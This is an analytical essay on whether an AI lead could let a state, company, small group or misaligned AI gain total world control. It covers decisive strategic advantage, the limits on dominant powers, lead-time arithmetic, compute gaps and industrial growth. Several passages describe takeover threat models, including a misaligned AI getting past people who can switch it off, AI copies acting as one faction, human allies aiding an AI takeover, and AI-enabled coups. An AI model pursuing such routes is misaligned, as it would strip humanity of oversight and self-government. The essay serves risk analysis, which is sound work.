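# When an AI-enabled power gap could lead to total control by one party

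## What total control means and what usually prevents it

Several researchers in AI safety and international security argue that advanced AI could give one party control of the whole world. That party might be a government, a company, a handful of people, or an AI system acting for itself. Large differences in power already exist, but the strong usually stop well short of taking everything. The United States is far stronger than Costa Rica, which has no army, yet Costa Rica governs itself. A supermarket chain still pays the dairy that supplies its milk, even though the chain is far richer. The strong hold back because conflict is expensive, victims retaliate, third parties take sides, inventions spread, and the strong need other people to work, fight and trade. The researchers worry that AI could weaken several of these constraints at once.

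Power here means an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, 2026) takes this definition from the sociologist Max Weber. A power gap is the difference in what two parties can make happen against each other's resistance. A party has total control when it can decide all important matters for everyone else and nobody can remove it from that position. Both conditions are needed because a mugger may control his victim completely but only briefly, while a constitutional monarch may be very hard to remove but decide almost nothing.

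Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work of humans across most of the economy. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as intended by the people they are meant to serve, and a misaligned AI has goals that conflict with those people's goals. An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. The statistician I. J. Good described this idea in 1965.

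### Singletons and decisive advantages

Most of this debate uses two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and effectively control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

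A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, and a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces on everyone else. The agency might run people's lives in detail, or it might enforce a few background rules and otherwise be almost undetectable. Total control by one party would make the world a singleton, but a singleton can also exist without it, as in a world republic where everybody has a real vote.

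Bostrom saw advantages in a good singleton, which could end arms races and solve other problems that separate powers cannot solve together. He also thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. His main evidence was the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, states and international bodies. That trend is decent evidence for larger political units but much weaker evidence that one party will dominate the others, since much of it consists of groups agreeing to cooperate.

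In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom also uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, technological or otherwise, big enough to let a party achieve "complete world domination". *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, splits his argument into two questions. The first is whether one AI project will get such an advantage, and the second is whether that project would use it to form a singleton. The questions are separate because a party can hold the advantage and never use it.

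Whether a technology gives one party enough of an advantage for total control depends on what its rivals have. The EA Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, apply the same reasoning to AI. A very advanced system might overwhelm anyone equipped with current AI, but it would not necessarily overwhelm a rival whose AI is one step behind, which is the kind of rival the leader will probably face. Descriptions of what superintelligence could do to today's armies are therefore weaker evidence that the leader could take total control than they seem.

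The power to devastate the world is different from the power to control it, though the two are easy to confuse. Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, coined the term "major strategic advantage" for the lower threshold. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) defines it as enough of an advantage to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI that acted too early might kill hundreds of millions of people and still lose. Evidence that AI could enable terrible attacks is therefore not enough to show that it could enable anyone to rule the world.

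### Must the holder be willing, and must the advantage last?

Later writers have tried to tighten Bostrom's definition, and they have pulled it in different directions.

Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* defines an actor as having a decisive strategic advantage if it could, acting alone, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it kept advancing, and if it would plausibly be willing to do so. Pimpale's example is a bioweapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few. A terrorist group might use it, but a democracy would not, even in revenge, so it hardly counts as an advantage for the democracy.

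Pimpale also replaces world domination with a criterion that is easier to check, which is whether one party can permanently halt its rivals' technological progress. He reasons that a party that can do this while continuing to advance will eventually dominate. One slightly odd result is that an enforceable treaty pooling AI development in a single international project, with strong punishments for countries that broke away, would give the project's joint leadership a decisive strategic advantage without any fighting.

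Other definitions put more emphasis on duration. *Demonstrating Restraint* (L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, uses a definition from a forthcoming manuscript by Coates, under which the holder must be able to get its way "across all levers of power" and sustain that position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) likewise reserves the term for a lead that the leader can maintain or widen permanently.

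A definition of total control is more useful for judging an actual gap if it leaves out willingness. Willingness matters a great deal for predicting what a particular government will do next year, but it can change while the capability stays the same, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Officials leave, new ones arrive, and those who remain may find conquest more appealing once it becomes easy. It is also unsafe to assume that an AI system would share human hesitations. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's argument that many of the constraints that stop people from exploiting a decisive advantage would not apply to a machine. For example, an AI might stake everything it has on a coin flip to double it, which people are reluctant to do.

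Duration raises a different problem, because a temporary lead can produce permanent control. A leader who uses an eighteen-month lead to disarm every rival may never need another. It seems better to ask about duration after asking about the advantage, and to keep Bostrom's plain definition of the advantage as superiority sufficient for complete world domination, whether or not the leader uses it and however long the lead lasts.

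The demand for permanence does reflect a difference in how rivals would react. Patell and Guest note that countries that expect to catch up need reassurance only until they do. Countries that never expect to catch up have much more reason to panic.

### Who would be in control

"America wins the AI race" could describe at least four outcomes, depending on who ends up in control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) assumes that a company, a country or a coalition of countries will build AGI at some point, then lists what might follow, from "not much", because competitors soon catch up, to a takeover by misaligned AI. A few insiders could also seize control of the company or the country. The party in control could therefore be a state (or a bloc of states acting as one), a company, a small group inside either, or a misaligned AI system.

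States already have most of what domination requires: armies, territory, tax revenue and, in some cases, nuclear weapons. A state might not even need its army to dominate others. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines whether the leading country in AI could grow until its economy dwarfed everyone else's, reaching a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

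In the United States, companies have the strongest drive and ability to build powerful AI, as Patell and Guest acknowledge, but they have no armies and operate on territory that governments control. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed a dissenting view to Grace's summary, estimated in 2014 that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A reader objected that a project could take over with far less than half the world's output, for instance by stealing what others produce. Christiano replied that an economically dominant firm seemed much more likely to have its own assets confiscated by force. He made an exception for very rapid jumps that catch everyone by surprise.

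Confiscation would give the state the company's lead, and ordinary procurement or closer ties between the government and the labs might do the same. Foreign governments may treat the company as part of the state before any of this happens. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated Google DeepMind's work, such as its Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A rival that thinks this way will respond to the company as it would to the Pentagon, regardless of the company's charter.

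In any state or company, a small share of the people make the decisions. Grace distinguishes the group that works on an AI project from the group that controls it. Thousands might build a system that five people direct. Normally those five would still need the cooperation of everyone below them. Stead and Hobbs note that heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them, and that company heads similarly depend on boards and executives. Loyal AI systems could do the work of those people and remove their veto, which makes an AI-enabled coup (a seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of human supporters) conceivable.

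A misaligned AI would begin without legal standing. It would also have to get other AI systems to cooperate, a problem that discussions of superintelligence often skip. Grace notes that AI systems could together be far more capable than all of humanity and still hold no strategic advantage, because different copies might work for different people and pursue different ends. To take over, the systems, or at least a faction of them, would have to act as one party.

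They would not have to fight alone, though. Commenters on Grace's post argued over the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, where a few hundred men won with the help of disease and large numbers of local allies. Some took the allies as a sign that the Spanish advantage was smaller than it looks. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher on AI risk, answered that an AI would have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions, one of them advised by the AI. That seems right, so counting robots is a poor way to estimate the danger.

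### Why the stronger party usually stops short

Retaliation is the best-known constraint. Once the Soviet Union had bombers and then intercontinental missiles, the United States could no longer expect to strike first without suffering a massive attack in return. Some American military circles had seriously discussed preventive war, but according to Pimpale, the chance of waging one without such retaliation dwindled from then on.

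Even a war that the stronger side expects to win may do more harm than the victory is worth. Earlier in the Cold War, when the United States could deliver atomic weapons and the Soviet Union in practice could not, Eisenhower still recoiled from such a war. Pimpale quotes him as saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Some of the harm is moral and some is practical, since the conqueror takes over only what the war leaves behind.

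Bystanders can also prevent total control by joining forces against the strongest party. Napoleon could beat Austria, Prussia or both, but by 1814 he faced them together with Russia, Britain and others, and the coalition took Paris. Each member had reason to fear being next. Christiano expects wartime allies to share technology in a similar way, until at most a handful of blocs remain. A world with several blocs may be frightening, but no one party would have total control.

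Technology also tends to spread. Rivals copy it, spies steal it, and often the inventor sells it, because an invention is worth more the more widely people use it. Grace gives the example of writing. Its inventor might have seen it as a way to keep getting smarter in secret and then seize power, but would almost certainly have done better by sharing it. Whether AI will spread in the same way is disputed, and RAND describes two positions. One is that rivals will invest and imitate, so early leads in AGI will erode and only the speed is uncertain. The other is that AGI differs from earlier technologies in ways that would let a leader entrench itself permanently.

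Powerful people also depend on the cooperation of those they have power over. A factory owner can fire any worker who causes trouble, but can't fire all of them and still fill orders. Workers know this, which is why strikes work. Governments depend on soldiers, tax collectors and police in the same way. Stead and Hobbs list labour, market power, military service and cooperation in government as the ways ordinary people have kept a stake in the systems they live under, and observe that automation could undermine each of them.

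Trade gives the stronger party another reason to leave weaker parties independent. A supermarket could probably drive a dairy that supplies it into bankruptcy and buy the cows cheaply. But it would then have to run a dairy, which it doesn't know how to do, and its other suppliers would notice what it had done, so it is easier to keep buying the milk. The supermarket could survive without this particular dairy, unlike its workers, but it does better by trading with it.

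These constraints can fail separately. A dictator with a perfect missile defence would still need soldiers, and an army of robots would not stop a submarine from launching its missiles. But the constraints all depend on there being somewhere outside the state, as Bostrom pointed out when he asked what happens if a singleton turns bad. When a single state goes bad today, other states can overtake or invade it, its people can leave, better ideas and technologies come in from abroad, and the example of happier countries encourages reformers at home. None of this could happen under a singleton, because nowhere would be outside it. A well-designed singleton might deliberately preserve different societies within itself for this reason, but a bad one would have little motive to.

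### Hobbes and Hume on extreme gaps

Philosophers noticed long ago that much of this restraint rests on people being roughly equal in strength. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that differences in strength and cleverness matter little because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest". The weak can do it by "secret machination", such as attacking the strong in their sleep, or by banding together with others in the same danger.

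Hobbes thought that rough equality between people leads to war. Each person can hope to take what the others have, so each must fear the others. The reasonable response to that fear is to strike first and keep subduing people until nobody else is powerful enough to be a threat. Among equals nobody gets that far, so the war ends only when everyone submits to a common ruler. But a party that could get that far would feel safe only once it had total control, so it could seek total control out of fear, even if it had no love of domination.

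Hobbes also wrote that a group's security depends on its strength relative to the enemy's, not on any fixed number of members. A group is safe when the enemy's odds of winning are not so plainly good that he is tempted to attack. By that test, both of the weak man's weapons look vulnerable to AI. Good enough surveillance would defeat secret plots, and if one side can add forces by adding computers, the weak may no longer be able to close the gap by banding together.

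In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined creatures living among us who can reason but are so weak in body and mind that they can never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoke them. He argued that we ought to treat them gently, out of humanity, but would owe them no justice, and that they could own nothing against our wishes: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, reads the passage as adding to Hume's account the condition that justice is owed only within a society of more-or-less equals, where equality means the power to make others feel one's resentment.

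Many people would reject, as a moral claim, Hume's view that the helpless are owed gentle treatment but not justice, because they believe the helpless have rights. The view is harder to dismiss as a prediction, and in Hume's own example even the gentle treatment did not survive. He wrote that Europeans had so great a superiority over American Indians that they were tempted to imagine themselves in this position of absolute power, and they threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity." By Hume's telling, the gap was not absolute, but the Europeans behaved as if it were. People may therefore suffer the harms of an extreme gap before one exists, merely because the stronger side believes in it.

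Hume offered a more hopeful case too. He wrote that men, when united, were strong enough to subjugate women everywhere, yet women were commonly able to "break the confederacy" and gain a share of the rights. A ruling side made up of many people can split. He also thought that justice had come to cover more people over history as societies found advantage in dealing with each other. AI might change the conditions behind both hopes, since a single decision-maker with obedient machines has no confederacy to break and may have nothing to gain from dealing with anyone.

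### What to ask of any power gap

Anyone looking at a particular gap can work through eight questions, roughly in this order:

1. How large is the lead, and is it growing or shrinking?
2. Can the leader turn better AI into economic and military strength before others catch up?
3. Could the leader strike, or coerce, without suffering unacceptable retaliation?
4. Would rivals see the danger and stop the leader first?
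5. Does the leader still need other people to work, fight and follow orders?
6. Is there a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, and would the leader keep to it? Bargaining theory, the study of why parties fight when a deal would leave both better off, deals with this.
7. Is the weaker party worth more as a trading partner than as a conquest?
8. If someone did gain control, would it last?

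It would be a mistake to treat these as one chain and multiply eight probabilities together to get a tiny result, because different routes to control need different answers.

To outgrow the rest of the world, a state needs a lead that keeps growing, an economy that can absorb it, and rivals who do not intervene while they still can. Forethought's analysis of this route focuses on the economics and leaves aside whether rivals would intervene. Throughout, the state can keep employing its own citizens and trading with other countries, and it may never have to test anyone's nuclear deterrent.

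The success of a coup inside the leading state depends almost entirely on whether the plotters still need other people's cooperation. The country's lead over foreign rivals barely matters, and foreign missiles mostly don't either, because the plotters are taking over a government that already faces that threat. Their own colleagues, officers and courts might stop them first. If the coup succeeded, they would control one country, and to control the world they would then need that country to have the kind of lead that the outgrowing state needs.

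A misaligned AI has to get past people who can switch it off, and it needs people to run the power stations and chip factories until machines can. Retaliation works differently against it because its copies may be running in the data centres of the countries that want to retaliate. Its lead has to be measured against humans who have other AI systems helping them. Settlement and trade matter more here than in a coup, because they would be the only reasons for an AI that no longer needs people, and does not care about them, to leave them anything.

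## How large the lead is and whether it grows

People usually measure a lead in AI by lead time, the number of months a rival needs to reach the leader's present level of capability. Three months would be a small lead in most industries, but in AI its importance depends on how much the leader can improve its AI in that time.

### From months to capability

When both sides follow the same path, the gap in capability is the lead time multiplied by the pace of progress, so the same lead time produces a larger gap when research speeds up. At the pace before AI did much of the research, a rival three months behind is a quarter of a year of progress behind. If AI research runs ten times faster, the same rival is behind by 2.5 years of progress at the earlier pace. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, makes this point about today's AI companies, which are close together now but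 might not be once AI speeds up AI research.

The rival is also moving ten times faster, so it will reach the leader's present level in about three months rather than 2.5 years. The leader will have moved on by then, but any plan that relies on the rival lacking something the leader has today must work within those three months. That may be long enough to break into the rival's computers, but building a fleet of drones may take longer.

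This calculation assumes that the rival speeds up three months after the leader, on reaching the level at which the leader sped up. Other assumptions give very different results. In each row below, the leader is three months ahead at the start and immediately begins progressing ten times faster. Gaps are measured in years of progress at the ordinary rate.

| When the rival speeds up | Gap after three months | Gap after a year | Rival's lead time to make up after a year |
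|---|---|---|---|
| At the same moment as the leader | 0.25 | 0.25 | about 9 days |
| Three months later | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 months |
| Never | 2.5 | 9.25 | 9.25 years |

If only the leader accelerates, the gap grows by nine years' worth of progress every year, and the leader has years to use it. This is by far the most dangerous case. If both speed up at once, the lead shrinks to almost no calendar time. Both could speed up if the leader sells the models that do the research. *My picture of the present in AI* raises the possibility that Anthropic's public models speed up engineering more than OpenAI's internal ones do, in which case some of Anthropic's customers would be gaining more from AI than OpenAI.

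### Faster researchers and faster progress

This calculation uses the pace of progress, which rises much less than the speed of individual researchers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to produce this doubling.

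In Cotra's rough model, progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. Suppose each used to supply half. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and experiments get no extra computing power, the pace of improvement rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra estimates that doubling total progress would require speeding up researchers about tenfold, though she thinks the figure could be substantially higher or lower.

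If Anthropic's researchers work ten times faster but overall progress only doubles, a three-month lead is worth half a year of progress at the ordinary pace, not 2.5 years. *My picture of the present in AI*, which predates METR's study, describes a similar but smaller gap, with engineers working 1.6 times faster and overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster.

### Can gradual progress give one project a decisive lead?

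Takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches human abilities to AI that far exceeds them. If it takes a few days, the first project to start may finish before any other begins. Many people find a slower takeoff reassuring because they expect it to leave several projects with similar capabilities.

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a gradual takeoff could still give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He thought that at several points in the past three centuries, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was thirty years earlier. Warships, for example, went out of date so quickly that one new ship might have beaten an entire old fleet. No country took over the world, because none got thirty years ahead of all its rivals. If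 history runs ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough.

The main objection is that no project is likely to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied with a simple model in which each project can use its own secrets and everything that anyone publishes. Suppose the leader makes twelve discoveries a year, nine other projects make ten each, and every project keeps half of its discoveries secret. The others make ninety discoveries in total, but each adds only five secrets a year to its own stock while the leader adds six, so the leader's lead over each of them grows. It grows faster if discoveries also speed up research.

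He also doubted that leaks and spying would speed up tenfold just because research did. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but didn't test its first atomic bomb until four years after the United States did.

This is a good argument that gradual progress can still produce a decisive advantage, but weaker evidence that anyone will get one. The nine followers in the model could overtake the leader by pooling their secrets, and would have good reason to if they feared it. The thirty-year figure also comes from ships and guns that countries had already built in large numbers, and shipbuilding may not speed up as much as research.

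The number of competitors is also somewhat reassuring, because a leader has to stay ahead of whichever one turns out to be best. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese ones. However, all of the followers could still be far behind the leader.

### How close the rivals are in late 2026

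Cotra wrote in June 2026 that three leading American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years.

Estimates of the gap between the United States and China seem to conflict. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models performed 6% worse than American ones in June, after averaging 10% to 15% worse over the previous year. By October the gap was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. A month later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, describes an American lead of three to six months that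 is stretching to nine.

These estimates can all be right because the percentages compare performance, while the months compare dates. Test scores bunch together as models approach full marks, so a model that scores 97 may be much better at problems too hard to be on the test than one that scores 94. The nine-month figure is also partly a forecast of what American restrictions will do. By the earlier calculation, a nine-month lead is worth a year and a half of ordinary progress if progress runs at twice the ordinary pace, and seven and a half years if it runs at ten times that pace.

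Comparisons of public models also leave out unreleased ones, so a leader could be further ahead than its public models indicate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but that this argument fails once its internal models are included.

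### The pace inside the companies

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

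When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. Anthropic may be pulling away from everyone else, but METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The study used only Anthropic's internal data, so it cannot show whether OpenAI or Google has sped up as much. The test tasks also have clear answers, unlike much real work.

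OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often AI agents finish the research tasks that OpenAI's staff give them. In October, they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about 75% of complex tasks in writing the code that runs finished models. Tasks that agents do poorly can limit how fast research goes overall. If agents did half of all research work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would only go twice as fast. Success rates also depend on which tasks people choose to hand over, and they don't show how far OpenAI is ahead of or behind its rivals.

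Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. He adds that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, which is less than outsiders tend to assume. He still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research. If he is right about algorithms, much of a company's lead consists of ideas, which a rival can copy much faster than it can build data centres.

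Kaplan's article also includes Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. OpenAI had published its own record a month earlier. Having both records is useful, but loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two companies with the same loss could therefore have very different finished models.

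### How much computing power each side has

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about fourteen times as much. Cottier and Bye made their estimate by counting cooling units in satellite photographs, estimating how much power the buildings could use, and working out which chips Huawei had probably installed.

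Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance at about 75% in May 2025 and the Chinese share at 15%, a ratio of five to one rather than fourteen to one. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about twelve times Horinger's capacity.

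These figures don't measure how well either side uses its chips or how many it devotes to research. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones despite the difference in computing power, so followers must have other ways of keeping up.

### How followers catch up

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Stealing the weights would therefore save a rival nearly all the work of building it. If the thief takes a month to get the stolen model running, it is then only a month's progress behind at the ordinary pace, but ten months' progress behind if research is moving ten times as fast. The thief would also have the leader's automated researchers, though with fewer chips it could run fewer of them. It may struggle to build the next model, because the weights do not include the methods used to train them.

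Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a legal grey area. Parekh lists it as one of the three main ways Chinese companies have kept up, along with smuggling Nvidia chips and renting chips outside China. It works only while the follower can use the stronger model, so rivals can't distil a model that a company keeps to itself.

Ideas also spread through papers and conversations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. If that requirement falls by a factor of *f* each year, a rival with 1/*r* of the leader's computing power reaches the same level log *r* / log *f* years after the leader, provided it learns the new methods. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues that *f* may be about 60, in which case a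 rival with a fifth of the leader's computing power would catch up in just under five months. A critic objected that this estimate depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient methods. If *f* is only 6, the same rival needs about eleven months.

Even freely shared ideas may help the leader most. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In small training runs, switching to the transformer from an older design helped as much as having about six times the computing power. In runs a hundred times larger, it helped as much as having 28 times the computing power. If other ideas work this way, a rival with less computing power could gain less than the leader from the same published research.

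Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them, including knowledge of what failed. This may be harder to prevent than file theft. Segal writes that the United States attracts the world's most talented AI researchers, while China trains close to half of the top tier, which means many people could plausibly carry know-how from one country to the other. Fewer people might be able to do so if AI takes over most of the research and few people understand how the best systems work.

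Some companies publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough chips can run these open models, so the best one limits how far behind a well-equipped rival can be. If the best open model is six months behind the leader, anyone who can run it is at most six months behind. Rivals who rely on open models fall further behind if companies stop publishing weights.

### What keeps a lead in place

Secrecy does the most to protect a lead in ideas. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers." A company can also keep its best models for its own use. This costs it sales, although Kokotajlo pointed out that investors have funded AI companies through years of losses. Governments could help by guarding weights against foreign spies.

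Limits on computing power last longer because a rival cannot quickly copy a chip factory. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because American export controls restrict what it most needs to grow. A country with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and fewer AI systems that do research. Segal warns that if progress keeps requiring enormous computing power and AI begins to improve itself rapidly, countries outside the leading two may never catch up.

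Export controls have only partly worked so far. China can rent chips abroad without bringing them into the country, and the ServerNews report projected that this rented capacity would reach the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027. Parekh writes that in November 2026 the US government and American AI companies acted against smuggling, renting and distillation at the same time. If these measures succeed, they will probably take some time to affect Chinese models, because companies can keep using the chips and methods they already have.

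One way to try to prevent a decisive lead is to spread the leader's capabilities sooner. Cotra suggests requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally. Rivals could then speed up at nearly the same time as the leader, as in the first row of the table, if they could afford enough computing power. She is more doubtful about trying to keep several companies level. It would be hard to arrange, and a tighter race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe.

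### Signs that a lead is widening

The clearest sign of a growing lead would be that rivals take longer to match each new level the leader reaches. Measuring this delay requires the date when the leader first had a capability internally, not the date when it released a product. Observers also need to know the pace of progress, because a constant three-month lead can become more dangerous if progress speeds up. To gain total control, the leader would need a gap that rivals could not defend against and enough time to use it before they caught up.

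Another warning sign would be one company's progress accelerating while its rivals' did not. Detecting this would take studies like METR's at several companies, using the same tests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much research AI does and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If AI's share of this work rose at one company but stalled elsewhere, or if that company moved computing power from customers to its own research, its lead would probably be growing.

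Companies may not notice or report such changes promptly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Public rankings could be even more misleading, because if a leader stopped releasing its best models, its rivals would appear to be catching up even as they fell further behind.

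## Whether an AI lead becomes economic and military strength

A party with the best AI at first has only better software. To control others, it has to turn that software into power they can't resist, either by inventing better weapons or by producing far more of everything. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* draws a similar distinction between a sudden "wonder weapon", such as an overwhelming cyberattack, and a slower shift in the balance of power as militaries adopt AI widely. The slower route has more historical support. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) cites the historian Paul Kennedy, who showed that economic strength and general technological advantage have mattered more than particular weapons in deciding which states dominate.

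### Faster weapons research

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a one-year lead in weapons research would equal a ten-year lead at today's pace.

Their model includes two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, so a hundred times as many produce only about thirty times as much, and each discovery makes the next one harder. Allowing for both, they calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. Even in their conservative scenario, AI increases research effort ten-million-fold, which leaves a lot of room for error.

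Research also needs laboratories and equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for this by making the speed of progress proportional to (*C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3)^0.75, where *C* is thinking and *P* is physical labour and equipment. If *P* stays fixed, making progress ten times faster takes about 80 times as much thinking, compared with about 21 times if research required only thinking.

This formula favors AI because it assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. In reality, nobody can know that an engine lasts a thousand hours until it has run that long. In a footnote, the paper considers a formula in which additional researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments, and concedes that the case for a tenfold speed-up then "no longer seems clear".

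They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, partly because rapid progress in fields like mathematics and computer science would raise the average. The average matters less for weapons, because even great advances in mathematics can't replace missile tests. Those advances might help with cyberattacks, though, so if AI produces an early wonder weapon, it will probably be software.

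Armed forces also take time to adopt what researchers invent. NATO announced in August 2026 that its Maven Smart System, software that helps headquarters follow events and make decisions, was fully operational. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), this followed extensive testing, including exercises in which some 550 people used it. New hardware needs factories, maintenance and people or machines trained to operate it. A government in a hurry could skip some tests, but it would then risk discovering faults during an attack it can attempt only once.

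### Machines that build machines

An industrial explosion is rapid, sustained industrial growth that begins when machines can do the work of making more machines. Today, more factories would not be much use because there would be nobody to staff them. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AGI would make an industrial explosion possible even without new inventions.

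Turning an AI lead into economic and military strength would probably begin with AI systems directing human workers, since few capable robots exist now. The workers would build robots, which would gradually replace them. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a $100,000 robot and get just under six months. In either case, investors would rush to buy more robots.

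The robots would then build factories, including robot factories. A new high-tech factory usually takes one to three years to build, not counting permits, although Tesla built one in Shanghai in ten months. In a simple example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, automated factories can double their number in two years if they do nothing else. If three-quarters of them build new factories and the rest make other goods, the number doubles about every two and a half years. The factories also need power stations, which are slower to multiply because electricity is already a large industry. Binder expects generating capacity to take about four years to double the first time and two years the next.

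To estimate how fast the whole system could grow, Binder used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Aluminium smelters need machinery, for example, and machinery makers need aluminium. Once robots and chips replace workers, labour becomes another product industry can make. Binder used John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand while supplying all of its own inputs. He estimated that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If half of output went to people instead of further growth, output would double every 20 months.

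Those figures apply to an economy that already runs on robots. Binder expects the first doubling of overall production from today's economy to take several years, so yearly doublings would not begin as soon as somebody builds AGI.

### What could slow it down

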